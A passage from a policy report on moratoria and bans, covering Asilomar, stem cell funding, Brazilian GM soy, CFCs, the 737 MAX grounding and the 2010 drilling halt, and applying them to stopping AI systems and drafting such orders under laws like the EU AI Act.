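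The guidelines matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, only about one in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

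The scientists at Asilomar lifted the pause after meeting only the second of the letter's two alternative conditions. They still did not know whether the hazards were real, but they had worked out how to contain them. Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from the contained experiments. The NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after no experiment with it had caused harm. Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. If the signatories had insisted on proof of safety first, they would have blocked much of the research that supplied it. A moratorium that can be lifted once good containment is in place, without proof of safety, avoids that problem.

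The moratorium turned out to guard against a danger that did not exist, but it was not a mistake, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and the delay was short. The scientists are better criticised for what they left out. David Baltimore, a biologist who had signed the letter, opened the Asilomar meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but decided not to. The meeting produced good rules for laboratory safety but hardly any for what companies might do with the results.

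### Why a small field complied

The letter's eleven signatories included several of the scientists best placed to do the experiments it covered. When Cohen and Boyer agreed to wait, competitors had less reason to fear losing a race to them. Scientists also had no customers relying on the technique, because there had "as yet been no practical application" of it, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975).

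Funding became more important once the guidelines were in force, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the rules. A university biologist who lost an NIH grant could seldom replace it, and most were already used to guidance from NIH committees. The agency had never needed to threaten anyone over the 1974 letter, but its readers knew that the NIH funded their laboratories.

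Scientists also had reason to fear legislation. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. None became law, partly because Congress was divided. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because the NIH could revise them quickly as evidence came in, and it soon did. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that funds research has a conflict of interest in regulating it. His objection had merit, but funding research also gave the NIH its power over laboratories.

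That power was weaker where scientists had another source of money or a prize worth the risk. The Food and Drug Administration and other agencies made the few private laboratories follow the guidelines, but by 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. At UCSF, a researcher used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently without realising it, according to Yi. Colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February 1977 but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

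The strictest rules covered natural DNA from animals, because a fragment might contain an unknown virus. Boyer therefore arranged for chemists to build the insulin gene from scratch, which legally put Genentech's work outside those rules, and the company won the race in 1978. This counts as leakage if the rules were meant to stop companies from putting human genes into bacteria, but if they were meant to keep unknown viruses out of bacteria, they worked well, because they pushed a company towards a method that avoided the danger.

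### A city stops its universities

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a "Frankenstein" crawling out of it. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to *Current Opinion*, from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

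The researchers complied. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told the local newspaper Cambridge Day that some residents took the researchers' willingness to stop as an admission that the work was dangerous. Developers who agree to pause an AI system may face the same suspicion, which gives them a reason to refuse.

The council used the time to appoint a review board of ordinary residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and listened to both sides. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977, after rejecting a complete ban that Vellucci proposed. The law allowed experiments up to the P3 and EK2 containment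 levels, prohibited any that needed stronger containment, and set up a permanent committee to oversee the laboratories.

The moratorium probably stopped few experiments, because Harvard's laboratory was still a plan and research at lower containment levels could continue. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered the new law through, doubted that the work could be stopped altogether. *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Dalton's report for the Crimson, quotes her as saying that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Some research did move. Biogen, the company of the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. P4 was the highest level of containment, so the move cannot have raised much concern about safety.

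The rules lasted far longer than the moratorium. When companies wanted to open laboratories in Cambridge in the 1980s, the city extended its oversight to them, on stricter terms than it applied to the universities. Biogen opened there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks that clear local rules attracted companies. He is not a neutral judge, and Harvard and MIT presumably attracted them more, but the moratorium clearly did not drive the industry away.

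### Withholding money for stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to treat disease. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Many people objected on moral grounds because obtaining the cells destroyed an embryo. The dispute was not mainly about uncertain risks, so no experiment could have settled it. The case is still useful because economists have measured the effects of restricting the research.

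In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on stem cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. He did not restrict private or state funding, so scientists could still use that money to work on new lines. Most of the approved lines were of little use for treatment because mouse cells had contaminated them, and laboratories had to keep work on new lines physically separate from anything with federal support. Fred Gage, of the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because the arrangements took so much time and money.

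Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research fell by counting the later papers that cited any of 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They assumed that anyone building on the discoveries would cite at least one of the 16. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because other countries were catching up with the United States in science generally. So they also counted citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that American scientists had pioneered in the same year and that no government had restricted.

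Suppose foreign papers on stem cells double while American ones stay level, and papers on RNA interference double in both places. American stem cell research is then 50 per cent below its expected level. If American papers on RNA interference had also stayed level, the estimated shortfall would be zero, because American research would have been falling behind foreign research equally in both fields. The actual model also allows for the age of each paper and for the fact that some papers attract many more citations than others.

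By this measure, American stem cell research was about 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 per cent, and by 2007 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. State governments had little to do with the start of the recovery. Several promised money, but none awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

Scientists with other options recovered best. The 25 leading American research universities had an average shortfall of about 33 per cent, which had almost disappeared after 2003. Other American institutions averaged 46 per cent and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work separate from its federally funded laboratories. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then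 returned to the expected level, while papers by Americans alone fell furthest below it.

These figures need careful reading because the estimated shortfall was already about 51 per cent in 2001. Bush announced his policy only that August, and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists. The new administration had also frozen grant applications during its review. If this explanation is right, the prospect of a restriction caused much of the shortfall before anyone knew its terms.

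A second difficulty is that when the paper compares embryonic stem cell research with research on other stem cells, instead of with research on RNA interference, the American shortfall is clear only in 2002 and 2003. The paper treats this as a poor comparison because scientists could switch from one kind of cell to the other. But switching should have made the gap look larger, since it would have added to American research on the other cells. Perhaps the policy also hurt that research, because many laboratories used both kinds. Otherwise, American stem cell science may have been losing ground for some other reason.

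The study also cannot show how much research moved abroad (leakage). It compares American output with foreign output, so a shortfall of 59 per cent does not mean that American scientists did 59 per cent fewer experiments, or that foreign scientists did the missing ones. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field at the time, which would have widened the gap even if American research had not declined.

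President Obama revoked Bush's policy in March 2009. The moral question was still unsettled, and no evidence had emerged that could settle it. In the 1970s the NIH had paid for nearly all the research it wanted to control, and leading scientists had asked for the controls. After 2001, by contrast, private money for embryonic stem cell research roughly matched federal money, and most scientists thought the restriction was wrong. Furman and colleagues expect researchers to work around a funder's restrictions when a field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reasons for the restrictions. All three conditions would probably hold if a government tried to slow commercial AI by withholding research grants.

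### Are these cases typical?

Asilomar has become a model for later scientists. Once the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 was available, those who wanted limits on human germline editing (changes to DNA that a child would pass on to its own children) took much the same approach. *Trust in Science* describes how informal talks led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, followed by a larger conference. But a privately funded clinic in a country whose scientists had no part in the talks has much less reason to comply than a biologist in 1974 who depended on the NIH.

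Researchers have looked for other examples, partly to find out whether people could hold back advanced AI. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Maas argues that people have often delayed, abandoned or never built promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. His preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers only cases in which private actors restrained themselves with little help from government. It finds such cases rare, and only six seemed reasonably similar to AI development. Restraint was more likely when the field was small, the risks were obvious, the government looked ready to step in, and respected scientists or journals supported the effort.

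The two surveys do not contradict each other, because governments, markets and accidents can also stop a technology. This range of causes makes a long list of stopped technologies hard to interpret. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, and poor batteries may explain that better than any decision to hold back. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* cites nuclear power as a technology that existing institutions have paused for a long time. High construction costs also discouraged new reactors in many countries, so regulation may explain only part of the pause, though some of those costs came from regulation.

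Even a perfect list of successes would not show how often restraint works, because it would leave out the failures. Suppose all 160 of Maas's candidates are real successes. If people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, restraint would have worked four times in five, but if they had tried to stop 2,000, it would have worked less than once in twelve. Someone searching for restraint will find successes and overlook forgotten appeals that everyone ignored. Some successes are also missed, since a technology that a few people quietly decided not to develop may leave no record, and historians seldom write about technologies that nobody built.

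Another kind of selection matters more for AI. People are more willing to propose a pause, and to accept one, when they have little to give up. The biologists of 1974 gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, and Harvard had not yet built its laboratory when Cambridge intervened. High compliance in such cases is weak evidence of how people would respond if an authority asked for a sacrifice many times larger. To learn that, researchers would have to start with a list of proposed moratoria, including those that failed, and compare cases in which stopping required about the same sacrifice.

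The cases give some support to stopping a technology early. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread, because anyone copying it already has the designs and can see the benefits.

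## Earlier bans imposed after a technology was in wide use

In September 1998 a Brazilian judge suspended the sale of genetically modified (GM) soy. Farmers in the far south were already growing it from smuggled seed and carried on, and by 2003 the government had begun to legalise their harvests. Other attempts to stop a technology in use have been more successful. In March 2019 the US government grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in its territory with immediate effect, and the order held for twenty months. An international treaty ended most production of the chemicals that destroy ozone, although smugglers profited from the trade for a while. In 2010 the US government halted new deepwater oil wells for several months, even though a judge had ruled against its first order. People depended on all four technologies, so dependence alone does not explain why the soy ban collapsed.

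### How soy growers defeated a court

Roundup Ready soy, developed by the American company Monsanto, survives the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Brazil's biosafety commission approved it in September 1998. Greenpeace and a Brazilian consumer group had already won a court ruling that the crop needed an environmental impact study first. The court relied on a precautionary principle in the 1988 constitution (Bauer, 2006, *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*). In 1999 a federal court barred Monsanto from selling the seed until the government had issued rules on biosafety and labelling, according to the campaign group GRAIN.

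The suspension was effective against anyone who needed official permission. Monsanto could not sell its seed, and the number of approved field trials, 350 in 1999, collapsed the next year. The drop in trials made the suspension harder to lift, because the courts wanted an environmental assessment before any trial, and nobody could complete an assessment without trials.

Growers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, were getting seed from Argentina rather than buying it from Monsanto. They had done so since at least 1997, according to Embrapa, the national agricultural research agency. People called the seed "Maradona soy" after the Argentine footballer. The state's 500-kilometre border with Argentina has a long history of smuggling. In late 1998 the state's outgoing agriculture secretary estimated that 15 per cent of the local soy crop was already GM.

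Growers became more dependent on GM seed with each harvest. They could save seed from their own crop, so after the first purchase they didn't need to buy more from Monsanto or smugglers. They also avoided the licence fee, which *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003) put at $8 to $9 per tonne of soy. As the smuggled seed spread, it undercut the local seed banks that supplied conventional varieties. By September 2003, according to GMWatch's *GM soya illegal but government approved fertile ground for crisis*, farmers in the south were saying that they could get only GM seed and would plant it even if it was illegal. If they were right, growers could not obey the ban and still plant soy.

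The state government that took office in 1999 tried to enforce a "GM-free zone". That season its inspectors ran 700 tests on silos, confiscated 3,588 sacks of soy (about 215 tonnes) and referred 24 producers to the police. Farmers blocked roads and refused to cooperate. In November the vice-governor offered to suspend enforcement for three weeks while growers replanted with conventional seed at the state bank's expense, but the main farmers' federation walked out of the talks. The state parliament then blocked enforcement, arguing that GM crops were a federal matter, and the government did not regain the power for almost a year. Public support for enforcement was also limited. In a 1999 poll, 72 per cent of respondents said they would not buy GM food, but only 35 per cent thought the state should prosecute farmers for growing it.

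Nobody knew exactly how much GM soy there was, because the crop was illegal and official statistics did not cover it. In September 1999 the main seed producer put the GM share of the state's soy at 30 per cent. Two months later the state government, using test kits, found 4 per cent. Both the producer and the government had an obvious interest in their figures. By 2003 the usual estimate was 80 per cent.

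By then, strictly enforcing the law would have meant burning the crop and imprisoning growers for one to three years. The federal ministers for agriculture and the environment both accepted this, though they disagreed about GM soy. The ban also made the soy harder to export. In January 2003 China rejected Brazil's application to export GM soy, partly because Brazil did not officially recognise that anyone was growing it. In March the government allowed farmers to sell the crop they had just harvested. In September a second decree let them plant the seed they already had, provided that those who wanted to sell the crop promised not to buy seed of unknown origin again. The vice-president hesitated for three days before signing because the decree "contradicts Brazilian legislation", the news agency IPS reported. After two pardons in a year, few growers can have expected to be punished for planting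 again. A biosafety law made GM crops permanently legal in March 2005, and by 2026 nearly all Brazilian soy was GM, according to the Genetic Literacy Project.

The suspension worked much better in Brazil as a whole than in Rio Grande do Sul. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of Brazil's soy was genetically modified (GM) in 2003, although some traders put the share as high as 30 per cent. The share was about 80 per cent in the United States and close to 100 per cent in Argentina. If Brazil would otherwise have matched the American share, the department's estimate implies that only an eighth to a quarter of the GM planting the suspension was meant to prevent went ahead. On the same assumption, all of it went ahead in Rio Grande do Sul.

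Growers further north had not yet switched to GM soy, so they had little to give up. They also had customers who wanted conventional soy, because the European Union had its own moratorium on new GM crops. Bauer reports that Japan paid 40 per cent more for non-GM soy and that Europe was willing to pay 4 to 10 per cent more, but Schnepf found no premium large enough to offset the lower cost of growing GM soy. Bauer attributes the whole rise in Brazil's production, from 23 million tonnes in 1996 to 51 million in 2004, to conventional soy. That probably overstates its role, because soy farming was already moving north. Still, the ban clearly did not hurt the northern growers much, which helps explain why they obeyed it.

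### Ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners around the world before governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty limited the production and supply of the chemicals, and tightened the limits over time, without requiring people to discard their refrigerators. In 1990 its members agreed to aim for a complete phase-out by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The European Union stopped making CFCs in 1995 and the United States in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and some other needs.

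This timetable was workable because manufacturers could switch to substitutes. The first were hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons, which came next, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments have since had to restrict both, so Sunstein's warning about the risks of substitutes applies. But the substitutes meant people could still buy refrigerators, and the treaty would have faced far more resistance if they couldn't.

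Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a company that moved its factory to one of those countries would lose most of its customers. To encourage poorer countries to join, the treaty gave them more time to comply and technical support paid for by the Multilateral Fund.

The extra time allowed a black market to develop, because CFCs remained legal and plentiful in some countries after production had ended in others, and millions of existing machines still needed refilling. Smuggled new CFCs were cheaper than legally recycled ones, according to UIA's *Preventing illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances*, which puts the black market at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from an industry body, gives a figure of up to 38,000 tons for the mid-1990s. In an operation called Cool Breeze, American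 investigators found a series of illegal shipments centred on Florida, particularly the port of Miami, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group.

Smuggling did not defeat the CFC ban as it had defeated the soy ban, because a smuggled cylinder of CFCs refills only a few machines, while smuggled seed can produce a larger supply every year. Demand for CFCs also fell as old refrigerators wore out, since new ones used other refrigerants.

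The treaty also has an unusual advantage in detection, because CFCs end up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without the producer's cooperation. Unexpected emissions of one of them, CFC-11, led members to look for weaknesses in their controls. A 2019 paper by the treaty's secretariat considered illegal production, illegal trade and gaps in the procedure for dealing with countries that break the rules, according to the EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Even after the emissions were detected, governments still had to find the source and act against it.

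### Grounding the 737 MAX, and letting it fly again

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft before it knew the cause. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited similarities between the crashes that suggested "the possibility of a shared cause". AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that the European regulator and at least 42 countries had already acted.

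The order was simple to obey. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. Airlines could get permission to fly them empty for storage, repair or testing, so Boeing could develop a remedy while passengers stayed off the aircraft. Pilots who broke the order risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or losing their licence, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. Airliners are also hard to fly in secret. Boeing itself recommended a worldwide suspension, and airlines could use other models in the meantime.

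The investigation found seven safety issues. Because the FAA had approved the aircraft, it brought in outsiders, including a panel with experts from NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the automated flight control system. Boeing rewrote the software to rely on two flight control computers at once.

Validating the repair took longer than designing it. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists tests of how the software handled failures, which began in 2019 and finished in August 2020. Crews from four airlines joined workload tests in December 2019, and the certification flights followed the next summer. Auditors checked the software's development twice. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new pilot training, and the public could comment on the design changes. In September 2020 the head of the FAA took the training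 and flew the aircraft for two hours.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, but each grounded American aircraft needed new software, changes to some of its wiring, a sensor test and a readiness flight before it could carry passengers again (FAA, 2020). Pilots needed the new training, and FAA staff would inspect every newly built aircraft in person. Other countries had to make their own decisions about their airlines, but the FAA could restrict a foreign aircraft's access to American airspace if its home regulator did not require the same changes or something equally safe, under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020).

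The grounding is a good model for how to stop a product, but its timing is a poor example to follow. It came more than four months after the first crash, and the second might not have happened if regulators had acted after the first. But they had much less evidence then, because a single crash could not reveal a pattern.

### A drilling halt that survived losing in court

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Department of the Interior suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued with other companies. Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, asked in his ruling, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?", and on 22 June he issued an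 injunction against the moratorium.

In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana objected mainly to the lack of reasons for the halt. The department had applied it to water deeper than 500 feet, but that depth did not appear in the safety report behind the halt, and the draft that outside experts reviewed had used 1,000 feet. The department showed no sign of having considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules. The report's summary also implied that the experts had endorsed the halt, when eight of them publicly disagreed with it.

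The department promised a new order the same day and issued it on 12 July. A later appeal ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), calls the new order the same "in scope and substance" as the first, but with fuller reasons and more evidence. The new order defined the suspended drilling by the equipment used instead of the depth of the water. Feldman later held the government in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs, but the appeals court reversed his decision because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

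The injunction seems to have made little difference during the 20 days before the second order. On 8 July the appeals court refused to suspend it, because nothing indicated that drilling was about to restart. An industry lawyer at a meeting with officials took the promise of a second order as a signal not to spend money on resuming. An AI company in the same position could switch its service back on within minutes, so a badly reasoned order against a chatbot would probably fail faster than the drilling order.

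The economic cost of the moratorium was also disputed. *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (Mason, 2010) forecast substantial losses of wages and jobs, and an early analysis by the Department of the Interior suggested that the region could temporarily lose 23,000 jobs. In September a group of federal agencies reduced the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). They also expected drilling operators to spend $1.8 billion less over the six months. The earlier studies had assumed that companies would lay off all their rig workers, but the agencies learned from the companies that most crews were still on the payroll and nearly all the rigs were still in the Gulf.

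The agencies worked for the administration that had imposed the halt, and some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on drilling rose by 0.7 per cent between April and July, but clean-up work was also creating jobs there. Few workers claimed unemployment benefits because of the moratorium, but the self-employed could not claim at all. But all the studies assumed that drilling would have continued normally without the order, which is unlikely after such a disaster. The lower figure is more credible because it reflects what companies did. They may have kept their crews partly because the order had an end date, since an employer has more reason to pay idle staff for six months than indefinitely.

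The moratorium also left most of the industry alone. Oil production continued at the 591 active deepwater wells and at more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. The agencies expected the delay to reduce production by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, too little to noticeably affect the price of oil. An order to stop training new AI models would similarly let people keep using existing ones.

The government lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then engineers had sealed BP's well, freeing the equipment needed to respond to another spill, although investigators were still working on the causes of the explosion. The Department of the Interior said that before drilling, each operator had to show that it had binding commitments for equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with the safety rules. *Ban lifted; uncertainties still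 face Gulf* (Daly, 2010) reported doubts about how soon the jobs would return, so the moratorium's effects continued after it was lifted.

### Which AI services are like aircraft, and which like seed

The table compares the four cases with two ways of supplying an AI model.

| Technology | Substitute | Who can supply it | Can an authority detect use? | Licence it can suspend | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
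| GM soy in Rio Grande do Sul | Conventional seed, increasingly scarce | Any grower with saved seed | Only by testing crops | None for growers | Blocked by the rule on trials |
| CFCs | Other coolants | Chemical manufacturers and, later, smugglers | Yes, in the air | Production and trade controls | None intended |
| 737 MAX | Other aircraft | Boeing | Yes | Airline and pilot certificates | Repair, tests and training |
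| New deepwater wells | Oil from existing wells | Companies with floating rigs | Yes | Drilling permits | Safety rules and containment equipment |
| Hosted AI model | Often a rival model | Its developer and any licensed hosts | Yes, on the provider's servers | Seldom | Possible, but rarely set out in law |
| Open-weight model on private computers | Other models or older methods | Anyone with a copy | Hardly | None | Of little use, as copies keep running |

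A hosted AI model, like the 737 MAX, can be halted, repaired and returned to use. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) describes how access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. The whole process took less than three weeks. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, whereas the FAA published its reasons on the day of the grounding and its tests afterwards. The filter is also weaker evidence of safety than 20 months of work on an aircraft, because users may find another way around the safeguards. None of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed fully explains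 when a stopped system may resume.

Whether an AI service has a substitute depends on how much the authority stops. If it suspends one faulty chatbot, most users can switch to another, as airlines moved passengers to aircraft that did not share the MAX's fault. If it is worried about something all chatbots do, such as writing pupils' essays, switching to a rival is leakage, and the only real substitute is to work without a chatbot. Schools and offices can do that if they have kept their older methods, but if they have let those methods lapse, they are closer to the soy growers who could no longer find conventional seed.

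Few AI services depend on a licence that an authority can suspend. The main exceptions are products that already needed approval before they contained AI, such as medical devices and cars. A regulator can halt the use of these products, much as the FAA grounded an aircraft, and the maker has a reason to cooperate because it wants the approval back. A general-purpose chatbot usually needs no such approval, so a government that wants to stop one has to use a power meant for something else, as the US government did with export controls.

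Open-weight models are the closest match to soy seed, because anyone with a copy can make more without the developer's help. A model on a private laptop also releases nothing that scientists could measure in the air, as they can with CFCs. Inspectors would have to search individual computers for it, and inspectors in Rio Grande do Sul could not keep up even with crops in open fields.

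## Drafting the order: scope, authority, exceptions and conditions for lifting

Stopping an AI system that people already use requires a written order, and drafters have few good models to copy. They must decide what has to stop, who has to stop it, which legal power and evidence to rely on, and what would let the system start again. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful system and what is missing when nobody does.

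### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms that a nonprofit has run since 2020. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and coded each incident under fixed rules. He removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these, about 80 per cent.

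Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut a system off in 34. The other 32 stops used a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch.

The models also classified the 972 systems that carried on by whether anybody could have stopped them. In 340 cases, somebody could have and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but there was a legal gap in 506 cases and a technical gap in 126. A legal gap means that the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use.

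The balance depends heavily on the type of harm. The gap was legal in 92 per cent of economic cases, 90 per cent of societal cases and 83 per cent of cases involving information, but in 20 per cent of physical cases. For systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, such as driverless cars, it was legal in 14 per cent. So an authority worried about biased credit scores mostly needs a legal power, while one worried about delivery robots may first have to make the manufacturer build a way of stopping them.

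These figures are less reliable than they look. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake.

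The 80 per cent figure partly reflects what gets into the database, since a system stopped quietly before it does harm seldom makes the news. It also depends on a rule that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. This rule seems hard to apply consistently. The study counts it as a stop when Uber suspended self-driving tests after a fatal crash, but not when a shopping centre docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child.

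The split between legal and technical gaps is weaker still. Under the coding rules, deepfakes on platforms counted as a legal gap, although the rules also included the caveat that nobody can reliably screen for them. A reader who gave that difficulty more weight would class many cases as technical gaps instead, which would reduce the contrast with physical harms.

Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three apply to a system in operation. The Californian act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The survey leaves out vehicle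 codes and other laws on older activities that now involve AI, so it understates the powers that some regulators already have.

### The activity and the persons bound

An order can name a technology, a product or a use. A technology is easy to recognise, but an order against all face recognition would also stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces. Naming one product avoids that, though the supplier can release a slightly different version and customers can switch to a rival. Naming a use targets the harm most directly, but the authority then has to prove what the system was used for.

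The EU AI Act mostly takes the last approach. Article 5 is a standing ban on practices that companies and public bodies could already adopt with products on the market. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, of which eight have been illegal since February 2025. The ban on the ninth, which concerns intimate images and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The table draws on the Act's 2024 text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It also draws on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added the ninth practice.

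| Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies if it distorts their decisions and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Applies if it distorts behaviour and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Applies if they suffer in an unrelated setting, or unjustifiably or disproportionately |
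| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired data remains legal |
| Identifying people live in public places for law enforcement | Legal for three purposes, with authorisation |
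| Generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Intimate images must be realistic; duties differ for providers and deployers |

Because of the word "solely" in Article 5, a police force may still use software to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Assessing each case slows enforcement, but a broader wording would have covered ordinary police databases.

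A badly chosen scope usually becomes apparent when people obey an order's wording but defeat its purpose. An American court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, and the court held it in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that does not mention what the company did. Until the Court rules, a drafter would be wise to state the result the order must achieve as well as the act it forbids.

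Most of the Act's original prohibitions bind both the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The rule on live identification covers only use by law enforcement, so companies can still sell the equipment. Under the rule on intimate images, a provider may not offer a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. If an advertising agency makes ordinary posters with a poorly safeguarded image generator, the generator's provider breaks the rule but the agency does not.

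The Act also binds foreign companies that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act has less reach over open-weight models that a provider has already released. The Omnibus accounts for this, since which corrections are reasonable under it depends partly on a system's release strategy.

### The legal power

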